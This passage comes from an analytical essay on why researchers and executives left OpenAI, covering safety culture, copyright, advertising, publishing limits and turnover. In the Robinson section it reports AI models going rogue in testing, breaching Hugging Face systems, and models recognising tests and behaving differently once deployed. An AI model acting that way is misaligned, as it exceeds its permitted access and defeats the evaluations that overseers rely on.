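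Miles Brundage left in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last job, he advised executives and the board on how prepared the company was. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave. They had also driven the company's first system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and limits released alongside the model.

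In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. First, he lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write them. Second, he wanted to be, and to appear, less biased when he wrote about AI policy. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders what he thought the gaps were, so he expected to achieve more outside the company.

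Brundage's departure barely qualifies as one on principle. He objected to the publishing limits as they applied to him, but he did not accuse OpenAI of misconduct, and he thought most people with a chance to work there should take it. OpenAI offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without asking to review what he published.

Newspaper coverage of Brundage's post mostly focused on his statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and nor is the world. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. The line is therefore a weaker criticism of OpenAI than it looks out of context, but it does support the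 leavers' first premise, and Brundage's job was to assess that readiness.

Brundage's account of incentives matters more for their case. He argued that companies left alone will not necessarily give safety enough attention, because a company gains from moving fast while society bears much of the risk. Companies also cannot easily prove to each other that they are being careful, so each suspects its rivals of cutting corners, or expects them to start, and feels pressure to do the same. He said explicitly that he was not commenting on OpenAI in particular.

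Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, made a similar argument more bluntly on X. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would speed up if others were willing to cut corners.

If Brundage and Adler are right, better leaders at OpenAI would help less than Kokotajlo's criticism implies, because they would face the same rivals. Brundage therefore went to work on policy, where he hoped to change the rules for everyone. But while competition may have made computing power more valuable to OpenAI, it did not force the company to promise a fifth of it to one team and then turn down that team's requests.

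Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI on policy questions such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities, left later in 2024 for a more practical reason. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage resigned. Campbell told colleagues in her farewell message that she no longer saw a place for herself to continue this kind of work. She praised the company for supporting it until then.

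### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson resigned two years later, when the systems were far more capable. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led transparency work on its safety team. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities. He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, saying that the company's "culture is broken".

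Robinson, who had drafted the rules, said they were not enough. He described former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He blamed the pace, writing that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care that the technology needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "guarantees periodic failures". "Guarantees" is only a slight exaggeration, because the company discovers some problems only when they occur, and even a small risk at each launch adds up. If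 each of 12 launches carried a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

Periodic failures are tolerable while they are small, and much of the software industry accepts them. But Robinson argued that their scale "is growing as systems get more capable". An agent that makes a mistake may break into another company's computers, whereas a chatbot gives somebody a bad answer. Better guardrails help only if they improve faster than the damage grows. If each new generation of models failed half as often but did three times as much harm per failure, the expected harm would still rise by half with each generation.

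As evidence, Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, including when it breached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought such mistakes were typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wrote that a company that allows them is "no place to grow artificial minds" that might surpass human intelligence.

Robinson concluded that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants and the aviation industry, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). People will always make mistakes, so a safe organisation makes sure that no single mistake can cause a disaster. AI companies don't know how to do this, he wrote, but "other people do".

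Redundancy is appealing partly because, if a safeguard misses one failure in ten, three such safeguards together miss only one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. Robinson noted that AI models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and may behave differently once they are in use. This threatens the safeguards' independence, because a model that recognises tests could pass three of them for the same reason, and the three would then be worth little more than one. Sealed networks, limits on what an agent can reach and a second person's approval depend less on the model's behaviour, so they are closer to the idea Robinson borrowed from nuclear engineering.

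The comparison with nuclear plants also fits alignment poorly. Engineers know what a meltdown is and what causes one, but Robinson himself said that the AI industry had failed even to define alignment, let alone achieve it. It is hard to write a checklist for a property that nobody can define. His proposal is therefore most convincing for the failures he cited, in which human error let an AI system reach things it should not have. It helps less with giving the system the right goals.

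A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are sensible responses to the incidents, but they also fit the pattern Robinson complained about, because adding protections after a failure is learning by trial and error. But Constantin also reports that in the week of his essay OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, so the company does not always put the next launch first.

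### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI had defended its method long before Robinson criticised it, in a statement Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were so, the only way to prepare would be to practise for the jump, and a company would treat weak systems with more caution than they warranted. OpenAI says it handled GPT-2 this way, an early language model that it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and gradual release gives society time to adapt.

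There are good reasons to take this view. Millions of users will try things that a planning team would never think of, and some kinds of misuse appear only when people have a reason to attempt them. A company that withheld its models until it had planned for everything would probably plan for the wrong things, then release a much more powerful system into a world with no experience of the weaker ones. The industries Robinson admires also learned from experience. Aviation, for example, became safe partly because investigators studied crashes.

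Brundage, who had left OpenAI, attacked this defence in March 2025. He accused the company of rewriting its own history and said that its new position subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). His objection concerns the burden of proof. If testers cannot tell whether a new model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network, a company that must show the model is safe would hold it back. If doubters must instead show that it is dangerous, the company would release it and find out whether it helps criminals only after hospitals have been exposed to the risk.

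Robinson can accept that deployment teaches a great deal and still object, because the lessons are useful only if the company and everyone else survive its mistakes. Trial and error works well for harms that are common, small and easy to see, such as rude or false answers, but badly for harms that are rare and very large, and for models that hide what they would do. The disagreement is about whether each new system is similar enough to the last for small failures to warn of later, larger ones. OpenAI's view that progress is smooth implies that it usually is. Models that can tell a test from real use give reason to doubt this, since their good behaviour so far is weaker evidence of what they will do next.

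OpenAI's defence also doesn't cover some of Robinson's evidence. The company says it releases models gradually so that it can learn from how people use them, but the incidents he cited happened during testing. If a model can harm outsiders before release, a careful release schedule comes too late to protect them, and OpenAI needs the kind of containment Robinson wanted in place while it is still building the model.

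### A lasting culture and a single decision

Kalinowski and Robinson both thought that OpenAI had moved too fast given the stakes, and both made sure to praise their colleagues. But Kalinowski resigned in protest over one agreement, while Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson objected to how the company had come to work over months or years.

Kalinowski's complaint could be checked against a published contract, and OpenAI had already strengthened some of the wording before she left. The broader complaint, about OpenAI's culture, is harder to resolve because a company cannot change its culture in two days or prove in a press statement that it has. If the complaint is true, it is also more serious, since a hurried culture will keep producing hurried decisions. But it is hard to refute, because a critic can treat any accident as proof of a bad culture and dismiss a quiet month as luck. The promise of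 computing power therefore deserves close attention, as one of the few points on which the complaint could have been shown to be false.

Kalinowski's resignation over the rushed Pentagon deal adds an example, from someone outside the safety teams, to the earlier leavers' case against OpenAI's culture, but it doesn't prove them right. An ordinary company might also rush one contract in an unusual week, and Kalinowski did not describe the deal as part of a pattern.

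## Those who left over the company's mission and business model

A person can think that fears of superintelligence are nonsense and still believe that OpenAI has strayed from its mission. On this view, a research group founded to benefit humanity now needs so much money that the need for revenue determines where it gets its data, how it treats its users and what it publishes.

To show that OpenAI put revenue ahead of its mission, critics need cases in which the two conflicted and OpenAI chose revenue. Commercial success alone does not prove this. The company has argued since 2019 that it cannot pursue its mission without billions of dollars, and a lab that cannot pay for computing power benefits nobody. Some of the people who left thought they had found such a case.

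### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Sutskever. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and the seven founded Anthropic. Others followed soon after.

OpenAI's (2020) announcement of Dario Amodei's departure gave no sign of a quarrel. It thanked him, supported the move and said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". But the timing suggests that the group leaving may have disagreed with OpenAI about product work. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, and the same announcement tied research more closely to products by putting both, along with partnerships, under one executive, Mira Murati.

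Dario Amodei's explanation for leaving has become more critical of OpenAI over time. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group had believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. He also said its members "really trusted each other", and he made no accusations against OpenAI. By June 2026 he was asking why anyone should argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", Business Today (2026) reported. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's investigation quoted a harsher line from his private notes: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

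Daniela Amodei still describes the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI in gentler terms. In a Stanford interview introduced by McDowell (2026), she said the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". By her account, they wanted a company with safety and responsibility at the forefront, and it was easier to build a new one than to achieve that inside OpenAI.

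The departure of Anthropic's founders counts as one on principle only in retrospect, because they made no public objection when they left. OpenAI did not change course after they left. It kept selling access to its models and released ChatGPT two years later.

### Balaji and the training data

Suchir Balaji, an AI researcher, left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years and explained why in the New York Times that October. He had concluded that OpenAI was breaking copyright law by training its models on copyrighted material from the web, and that chatbots did society more harm than good, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he said, describing the attitude during his work. He saw ChatGPT as different because it was a commercial product that could compete with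 the people who wrote its training data.

US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji (2024) considered all four factors in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* and found that none seemed to favour OpenAI.

As evidence of market harm, he cited a study which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 per cent after ChatGPT came out. He admitted that the study found no similar fall at Reddit and that OpenAI does not disclose its training data. He also argued that because OpenAI buys licences from publishers such as News Corp, training without a licence deprives an owner of a fee. That argument is close to circular, because the owner is owed a fee only if the training is not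 fair use.

On the purpose factor in fair use, Balaji thought that ChatGPT did harm by replacing the originals. A hostile review may hurt a book's sales, but it doesn't replace the book. A programmer who asks ChatGPT why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal exactly 0.3 on a computer no longer needs Stack Overflow, even if the two answers are worded differently. The economic argument is persuasive, but the legal one is weaker because copyright protects the way someone explains floating-point arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself.

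His most original argument concerned the amount taken. OpenAI copies whole works to train a model, but the model rarely reproduces them, so one could say that it takes almost nothing. Balaji replied that copyright protects an author's choices, and he tried to measure how many of those choices survive in the output. His unit was entropy, which is the average unpredictability of text in bits per character. Call the entropy of the training text H(X) and the entropy of a trained model's output H(Y|X). If outputs across all possible training sets would vary at least as much as the text itself, then the share of information taken from the training data is at least

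1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

If English text has 0.95 bits per character and a ChatGPT answer has 0.19, the share is at least 80 per cent. Balaji estimated shares between 73 and 94 per cent for a few sample answers.

Balaji called the analysis "pretty rough" and warned that OpenAI's use of human feedback in training might inflate the numbers. A bigger problem is that his formula can't separate protected expression from facts, though it may show how much an answer depends on the training data. A model that always replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has almost no entropy, but its answer uses nothing that anyone owns.

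OpenAI answered that it used "publicly available data, in a manner protected by fair use and related principles". Meyer noted that plenty of copyright lawyers agreed. Balaji was not a lawyer, but some legal scholars reached a similar conclusion to his, including Charlesworth (2025) in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*.

The first federal rulings on training language models with copyrighted books went mostly against Balaji's view. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) examines the two cases, against Meta and Anthropic. Both courts held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but they disagreed about pirated copies and about parts of the market question that Balaji had put first. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the issue had caused "sharp disagreements" among judges too. Neither ruling decided whether OpenAI's own training was lawful. OpenAI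 defended the practice, and there is no public sign that it changed anything because of Balaji.

### Hitzig's argument against advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned in protest after two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She left on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Two days later the New York Times published her essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted.

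Hitzig began by saying that she did not think ads were unethical. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can fund access for people who cannot afford a subscription, so pointing out that free services need funding does not address her objection.

She then argued that users have confided medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God to ChatGPT, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. She called the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". People also reveal their illnesses to search engines, but few explain why they are frightened.

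She inferred that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She gave no example of an ad that had done so, though one was very unlikely to exist in the first week of a test.

Hitzig's argument rested mainly on incentives. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but not the later ones, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent. It had promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, but later dropped the votes. The Federal Trade Commission also found that privacy changes Facebook had marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed both on an advertising model that rewarded engagement above everything else.

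One company's history cannot show that another will repeat it, and OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and business customers. But OpenAI can change its own advertising rules. The day after the ads launched, Battelle (2026) pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that the company had reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models".

Finally, Hitzig argued that the erosion might already have begun. She cited reports that OpenAI was optimising for daily active users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering, which could leave people dependent on it. This is her weakest evidence, because the reported behaviour predates the ads and a subscription business also wants its customers back every day. But the reports do suggest that OpenAI will sometimes put growth ahead of its users' interests, and advertising gives it another reason to do so.

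### Her alternatives and OpenAI's answer

Hitzig thought OpenAI could avoid ads without excluding the poor. One alternative was a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work employees once did, such as a property platform that generates its listings, to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. She compared this to the fund that American telecom carriers must pay into for rural and low-income customers. The carriers have no choice, but if OpenAI alone added a surcharge, its business customers could go to a competitor.

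She would also have accepted ads if a board of independent experts and users' representatives had binding control over which conversations OpenAI could use for targeting. She cited as precedents the German companies whose workers hold up to half the seats on the supervisory board, and Meta's Oversight Board, although she noted that critics doubt its efficacy. This proposal fits her diagnosis best because it takes the power to change the rules away from the company that profits from changing them, which is also why OpenAI is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

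Her last suggestion was to put users' data in a trust or cooperative legally required to act for them. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. That works for an occasional medical study, but people who chat every day would have to delegate nearly all such decisions, and the quality of the scheme would depend on whom they chose.

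OpenAI had published most of its answer before Hitzig resigned. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the executive Fidji Simo promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that OpenAI would never sell conversations to advertisers and that users could turn off personalisation. She also said the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would always offer a way to avoid ads. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health or politics. It said the ads would help give more people access, with looser limits on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription.

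Altman made the same argument more combatively that February, after Anthropic mocked the idea in its Super Bowl commercials. According to AIChief, he called Anthropic "dishonest", said it made an expensive product for "rich people" and wrote that "access creates agency".

Keeping ads away from health topics addresses Hitzig's most alarming example, provided that OpenAI can recognise those conversations. The privacy promise addresses much less, because Hitzig was worried about what OpenAI would do with the archive. The promise stops advertisers from reading chats, but OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks ads using the current topic, past chats and earlier responses to ads. The promise about time spent is also incomplete, since a company can pursue daily users without trying to lengthen their visits.

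Outsiders also cannot easily verify that answers stay independent. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users have no access to the training process and cannot audit whether responses subtly favour a product. OpenAI's principles did not include an outside body to check this for them.

### How advertising in ChatGPT stands now

OpenAI went ahead with ads, although Altman had called them a "last resort" two years earlier, as Tangermann reports in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. In March 2026 the company said it was "seeing no impact on consumer trust metrics" and announced that it would expand the ads beyond the United States. The finding on trust is mildly reassuring, but trust metrics will not detect manipulation that users don't notice.

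The ad business then grew very fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some agencies had complained days earlier that the ads were not performing. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. Ads still appear only on the Free and Go tiers.

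Ads in ChatGPT no longer appear only below an answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads that run while ChatGPT generates an image. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, described how a language model now interprets what a user wants across several turns of a conversation to select an ad. OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). A sponsored agent may be harder to keep visibly separate from ChatGPT's own advice than a link at the bottom of the screen.

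Hitzig was right that the first version would not last. Her more serious prediction was that OpenAI would override its own rules. These changes do not show that it has, because the principles allowed for new formats. But eight months is a short time to judge by. Facebook took years to weaken its promises, and OpenAI's planned stock market listing would bring in shareholders who want revenue to keep growing.

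### Cunningham and the economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT, left in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on reporting by Wired. Wired's sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work showing that AI could harm the economy, and that at least one other member of his team had left.

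Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said that because it also puts AI into the world, it should build solutions and not only publish research about the problems. That fairly describes a company's purpose, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would publish an unwelcome finding about jobs. If readers cannot tell, they have reason to discount the welcome findings too.

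Cunningham's case is weaker than Hitzig's. His message was internal and the press learned of it from unnamed sources, so he did not clearly leave on principle by the definition used here. He was not the first to raise the problem. Brundage had complained about publishing limits a year earlier, and Altman had once rebuked Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Kwon did not promise the economists more independence. Cunningham now works on evaluating AI at METR, an outside research organisation.

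### Whether a rival does more than a critic

Unlike Balaji, Hitzig and Cunningham, the Amodeis built a competitor. The argument for doing so is that a company can ignore an essay but has to respond when it loses staff and customers. Anthropic gave unhappy employees somewhere to go, and both Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, went there in 2024. Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, began to wonder as early as 2021 whether the defections had made OpenAI lose its edge. OpenAI has evidently kept its commercial edge, with 1.2 billion weekly users, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* calls Anthropic its biggest competitor.

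However, competition only pushes a company towards what customers will pay for. Daniela Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want a model that makes things up. In that market, a more careful rival can win customers until OpenAI matches it. But OpenAI took its ads to 89 countries even though Anthropic has said it will never run ads on Claude. Hitzig had explained that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. A company can even gain business from a rival's scruples, as OpenAI did when it signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

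One objection is that a new competitor speeds up the race its founders were worried about. Anthropic had to build the same kind of system and raise money on the same kind of promise, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* said that Anthropic arguably studies how models go wrong more than anyone, but still pushes "just as aggressively" towards the next level of capability. Anthropic had released five major models in a year. In February 2026, just after the company raised $30 billion, Dario Amodei said that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (Fortune, 2026). The week Hitzig left OpenAI, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

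Anthropic's defenders can reply that Google and xAI would have raced OpenAI anyway, so Anthropic's entry sped up the race less than it seems. They can also say that a company at the frontier can hold something back. Daniela Amodei gave the example of Anthropic declining to release its Mythos-class model generally, because of the risk of cyberattacks, although customers wanted it. That is real restraint, and it cost Anthropic sales. But how much it improves safety depends on how soon another company releases a model that can do the same things, and by leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders gave up any direct say over when OpenAI does so.

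## The cofounders' exits and the case that turnover is ordinary

Kalinowski, Leike and Hitzig each publicly explained why they were leaving OpenAI. Most of the company's cofounders gave either no reason or one that had little to do with its conduct, but press reports often group their departures with the others. OpenAI replies that people leave fast-growing companies all the time. The cofounders are a useful first test of that claim because there are only eleven and most of their careers are public.

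### Where the eleven are now

In its 2015 launch post, OpenAI named seven engineers and scientists as founding members besides Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman.

| Cofounder | Left | Public reason | Next post | On principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | 2016 | None known | Stripe, a payments company | Not shown |
| Trevor Blackwell | About 2017 | None known | Unclear | Not shown |
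| Vicki Cheung | About 2018 | None known | Lyft, a ride-hailing company | Not shown |
| Elon Musk | February 2018 | Possible conflict with Tesla's AI work | Stayed at Tesla and SpaceX | Not at the time |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | None known | Google | Not shown |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2017, and again in February 2024 | Personal projects (2024) | Tesla, then his own education company | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A project that mattered to him personally | Safe Superintelligence, his own company | No |
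| John Schulman | August 2024 | More alignment work and hands-on research | Anthropic | No |
| Wojciech Zaremba | March 2026 | To work on "AI resilience" | OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Greg Brockman | Still president | – | – | Quit in protest in November 2023, but returned |
| Sam Altman | Still chief executive | – | – | – |

Altman and Brockman are the only two still at the company. Brockman took a sabbatical in August 2024 and returned, though some observers had doubted that he would. He was president in September, when Thompson (2026) spoke to him for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and in November OpenAI moved its hardware teams into his organisation.

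In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba was joining the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, as head of AI resilience. A month later, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted only two remaining cofounders. That is correct for the company alone, but the count is three if the Foundation is included.

Nothing about Zaremba's move suggests a protest. His new programme funds work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on children. He argued in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) that "there is no way to align fire" and that society has to become resilient to what AI does. Altman called this approach to safety "critical" when he announced the move, according to Business Today (2026).

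The dates weaken the idea that the founders left because OpenAI had become a business. Vagata, Blackwell, Cheung, Musk and Kingma all left before the company created its for-profit arm in March 2019. No other cofounder left for good until 2024, when Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman did so within six months of each other. They left soon after the board crisis, so a connection is plausible, but none of them gave the crisis as his reason.

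The departure of most of the founding team is also weak evidence of a revolt by itself. If each of the eleven founders had a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the expected number still there after eleven years would be 11 × 0.85¹¹, or about 1.8. The actual number is two, or three with Zaremba. However, founders usually have more power and equity than other employees, so one might expect them to stay longer than this, and a steady yearly rate cannot explain why three left in one half-year.

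### Musk, Sutskever and Schulman

Musk, a co-chair and donor, left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that he was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. A year later Musk added that he had needed to concentrate on Tesla and SpaceX, that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for staff, and that he had disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do.

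Only this disagreement could make his exit one of principle, and Musk listed it beside several practical reasons. He has since accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, most prominently in his lawsuit. But OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a year after he left, so he could only have been objecting to plans for it. OpenAI says Musk supported a for-profit company in 2017 as long as he controlled it, and that he left when the others refused. In *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, The Verge's podcast *Decoder* discussed the early emails that came out at the trial and described the founders as trying to work out who would control AGI if they ever built it. A quarrel about control can involve principle, since Musk might sincerely have thought himself the safest person to have it, but his exit is still a poor example of someone leaving because the organisation had gone wrong.

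Sutskever had much stronger private objections. He wrote the memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, voted to remove him and apologised within days. Hetzner (2024) notes in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that the public hardly saw Sutskever between then and his resignation in May 2024. People online had spent months asking what he had seen inside the company that frightened him.

In his farewell, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati by name and said he was leaving for a project he would describe later.

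It is unclear whether Sutskever's farewell praise was sincere. A non-disparagement clause could explain a critic's silence, but it does not require praise. He may have regained his trust in Altman, or he may have wanted to spare former colleagues another public fight. His next step is better evidence of an objection than his farewell. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only one product, safe superintelligence, and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. The technology writer M.G. Siegler observed that this sounded a lot like OpenAI's original mission statement.

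It sounds like an implied criticism, but the definition used here requires a public objection, and a scientist can want a purer laboratory without believing that anyone at the old one did wrong. In his 2026 testimony about the memo, Sutskever explained why he wanted Altman gone in 2023, but not why he himself left six months later.

Schulman helped invent the training methods behind ChatGPT. According to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), he joined OpenAI's new safety committee in May 2024, the month Leike accused the company of neglecting safety. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, and Fortune (2024) reported the move as part of the loss of OpenAI's original team. He looks very much like an objector because he left to do safety research at a rival known for safety.

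Schulman denied it, writing that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, not because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. He said the company's leaders had been committed to investing in that research. This statement deserves some weight because he could have omitted it and it directly contradicted Leike. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up, which also fits the simpler explanation that he was looking for the right place to do research.

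So none of the nine lasting exits, counting Zaremba's, can be shown to have been on principle at the time. In retrospect, there is a weak case that Musk's was. Brockman is the only cofounder who clearly quit over the organisation's conduct, and he did so in defence of Altman and returned within days. Some of the four who left for unknown reasons may have had objections, but all four had left by 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with no products to release too quickly.

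### OpenAI's case that people simply leave

Brockman gave OpenAI's response on CNBC on 17 August 2026, after several senior executives had left in about a month. He said the departures were not unusual and that OpenAI differed from other organisations because "we are so much in the spotlight", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He added that he and Altman were constants and that a succession of other leaders had made the company stronger.

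OpenAI's growth supports this argument. The company had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis. By July 2026 it had roughly 4,500, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart published by The Information. If 15 per cent of employees left each year, OpenAI would lose about 115 people annually at the earlier size and 675, or 13 a week, at the later one. A newspaper that reported the same fraction of exits each year would print almost six times as many stories, even though employees were no more likely to leave.

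Rivals have also tried to hire OpenAI's researchers from the beginning. Zaremba described the offers he got from competitors just before the 2015 launch as "borderline crazy" and turned them down. The field has far more money now, and former colleagues have founded companies that need the same skills. After five years at OpenAI, an employee can now leave for a larger role, more equity or their own company without being unhappy at OpenAI.

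OpenAI's planned stock market listing is another reason for turnover. Companies often replace leaders before they go public, because running a listed business takes different skills from building a new one. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) concluded that strategy explained the summer's changes better than the general competition for AI talent. More than a dozen executives had left since January. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) attributes some of the exits to illness and others to Altman's drive to cut costly projects and promote those that earn money. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down because of a chronic illness. Chris Malone, who ran data centres, left after OpenAI reorganised the infrastructure team.

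Many people who leave OpenAI speak warmly of it. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer who had been there for eight years, said he was leaving to "start something new" and was "not going far" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Brundage had criticisms but still advised people to work there. If OpenAI were as badly run as its harshest critics believe, more former employees would probably say so, especially those wealthy enough not to fear a lawsuit.

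The best evidence for the company's view is a count from 2024. More than 700 employees had signed the letter that demanded Altman's return, which gave outsiders a nearly complete staff list. For *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, Sherwood News had a data firm check 702 of those names against LinkedIn and other public records. By September 2024, ten months after the letter, 41 had changed employers. That is about 6 per cent, or roughly 7 per cent a year, less than half the rate in the examples above.

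The count probably misses some people, since not everyone updates a profile after leaving. It is also based on people who had signed a letter supporting Altman, who were presumably less likely than others to leave in protest. But even if the real figure were twice as high, it would not show that staff were fleeing the company.

### Where the explanation falls short

Low turnover across the company makes the losses in AGI safety harder to explain. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of some 30 people who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI during several months of 2024, while turnover among the wider staff was a few per cent. If 30 people each had a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a year, the chance that 14 or more would leave is about 1 in 25,000. At 30 per cent, it is still only about 1 in 25.

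Those odds overstate the case because the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. The board crisis, the shortage of computing power and the break-up of the Superalignment team affected everyone. Kokotajlo's list also includes Schulman, who denied leaving over a lack of support for safety. The figures make it very unlikely that those losses were ordinary turnover, but they don't show how many of the 14 were objecting to anything.

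Altman came close to conceding that safety staff differed from the rest when he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not suit much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder reported that he defended his habit of changing course in the same profile. He said that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes, but that such a leader does not suit a field that moves so fast.

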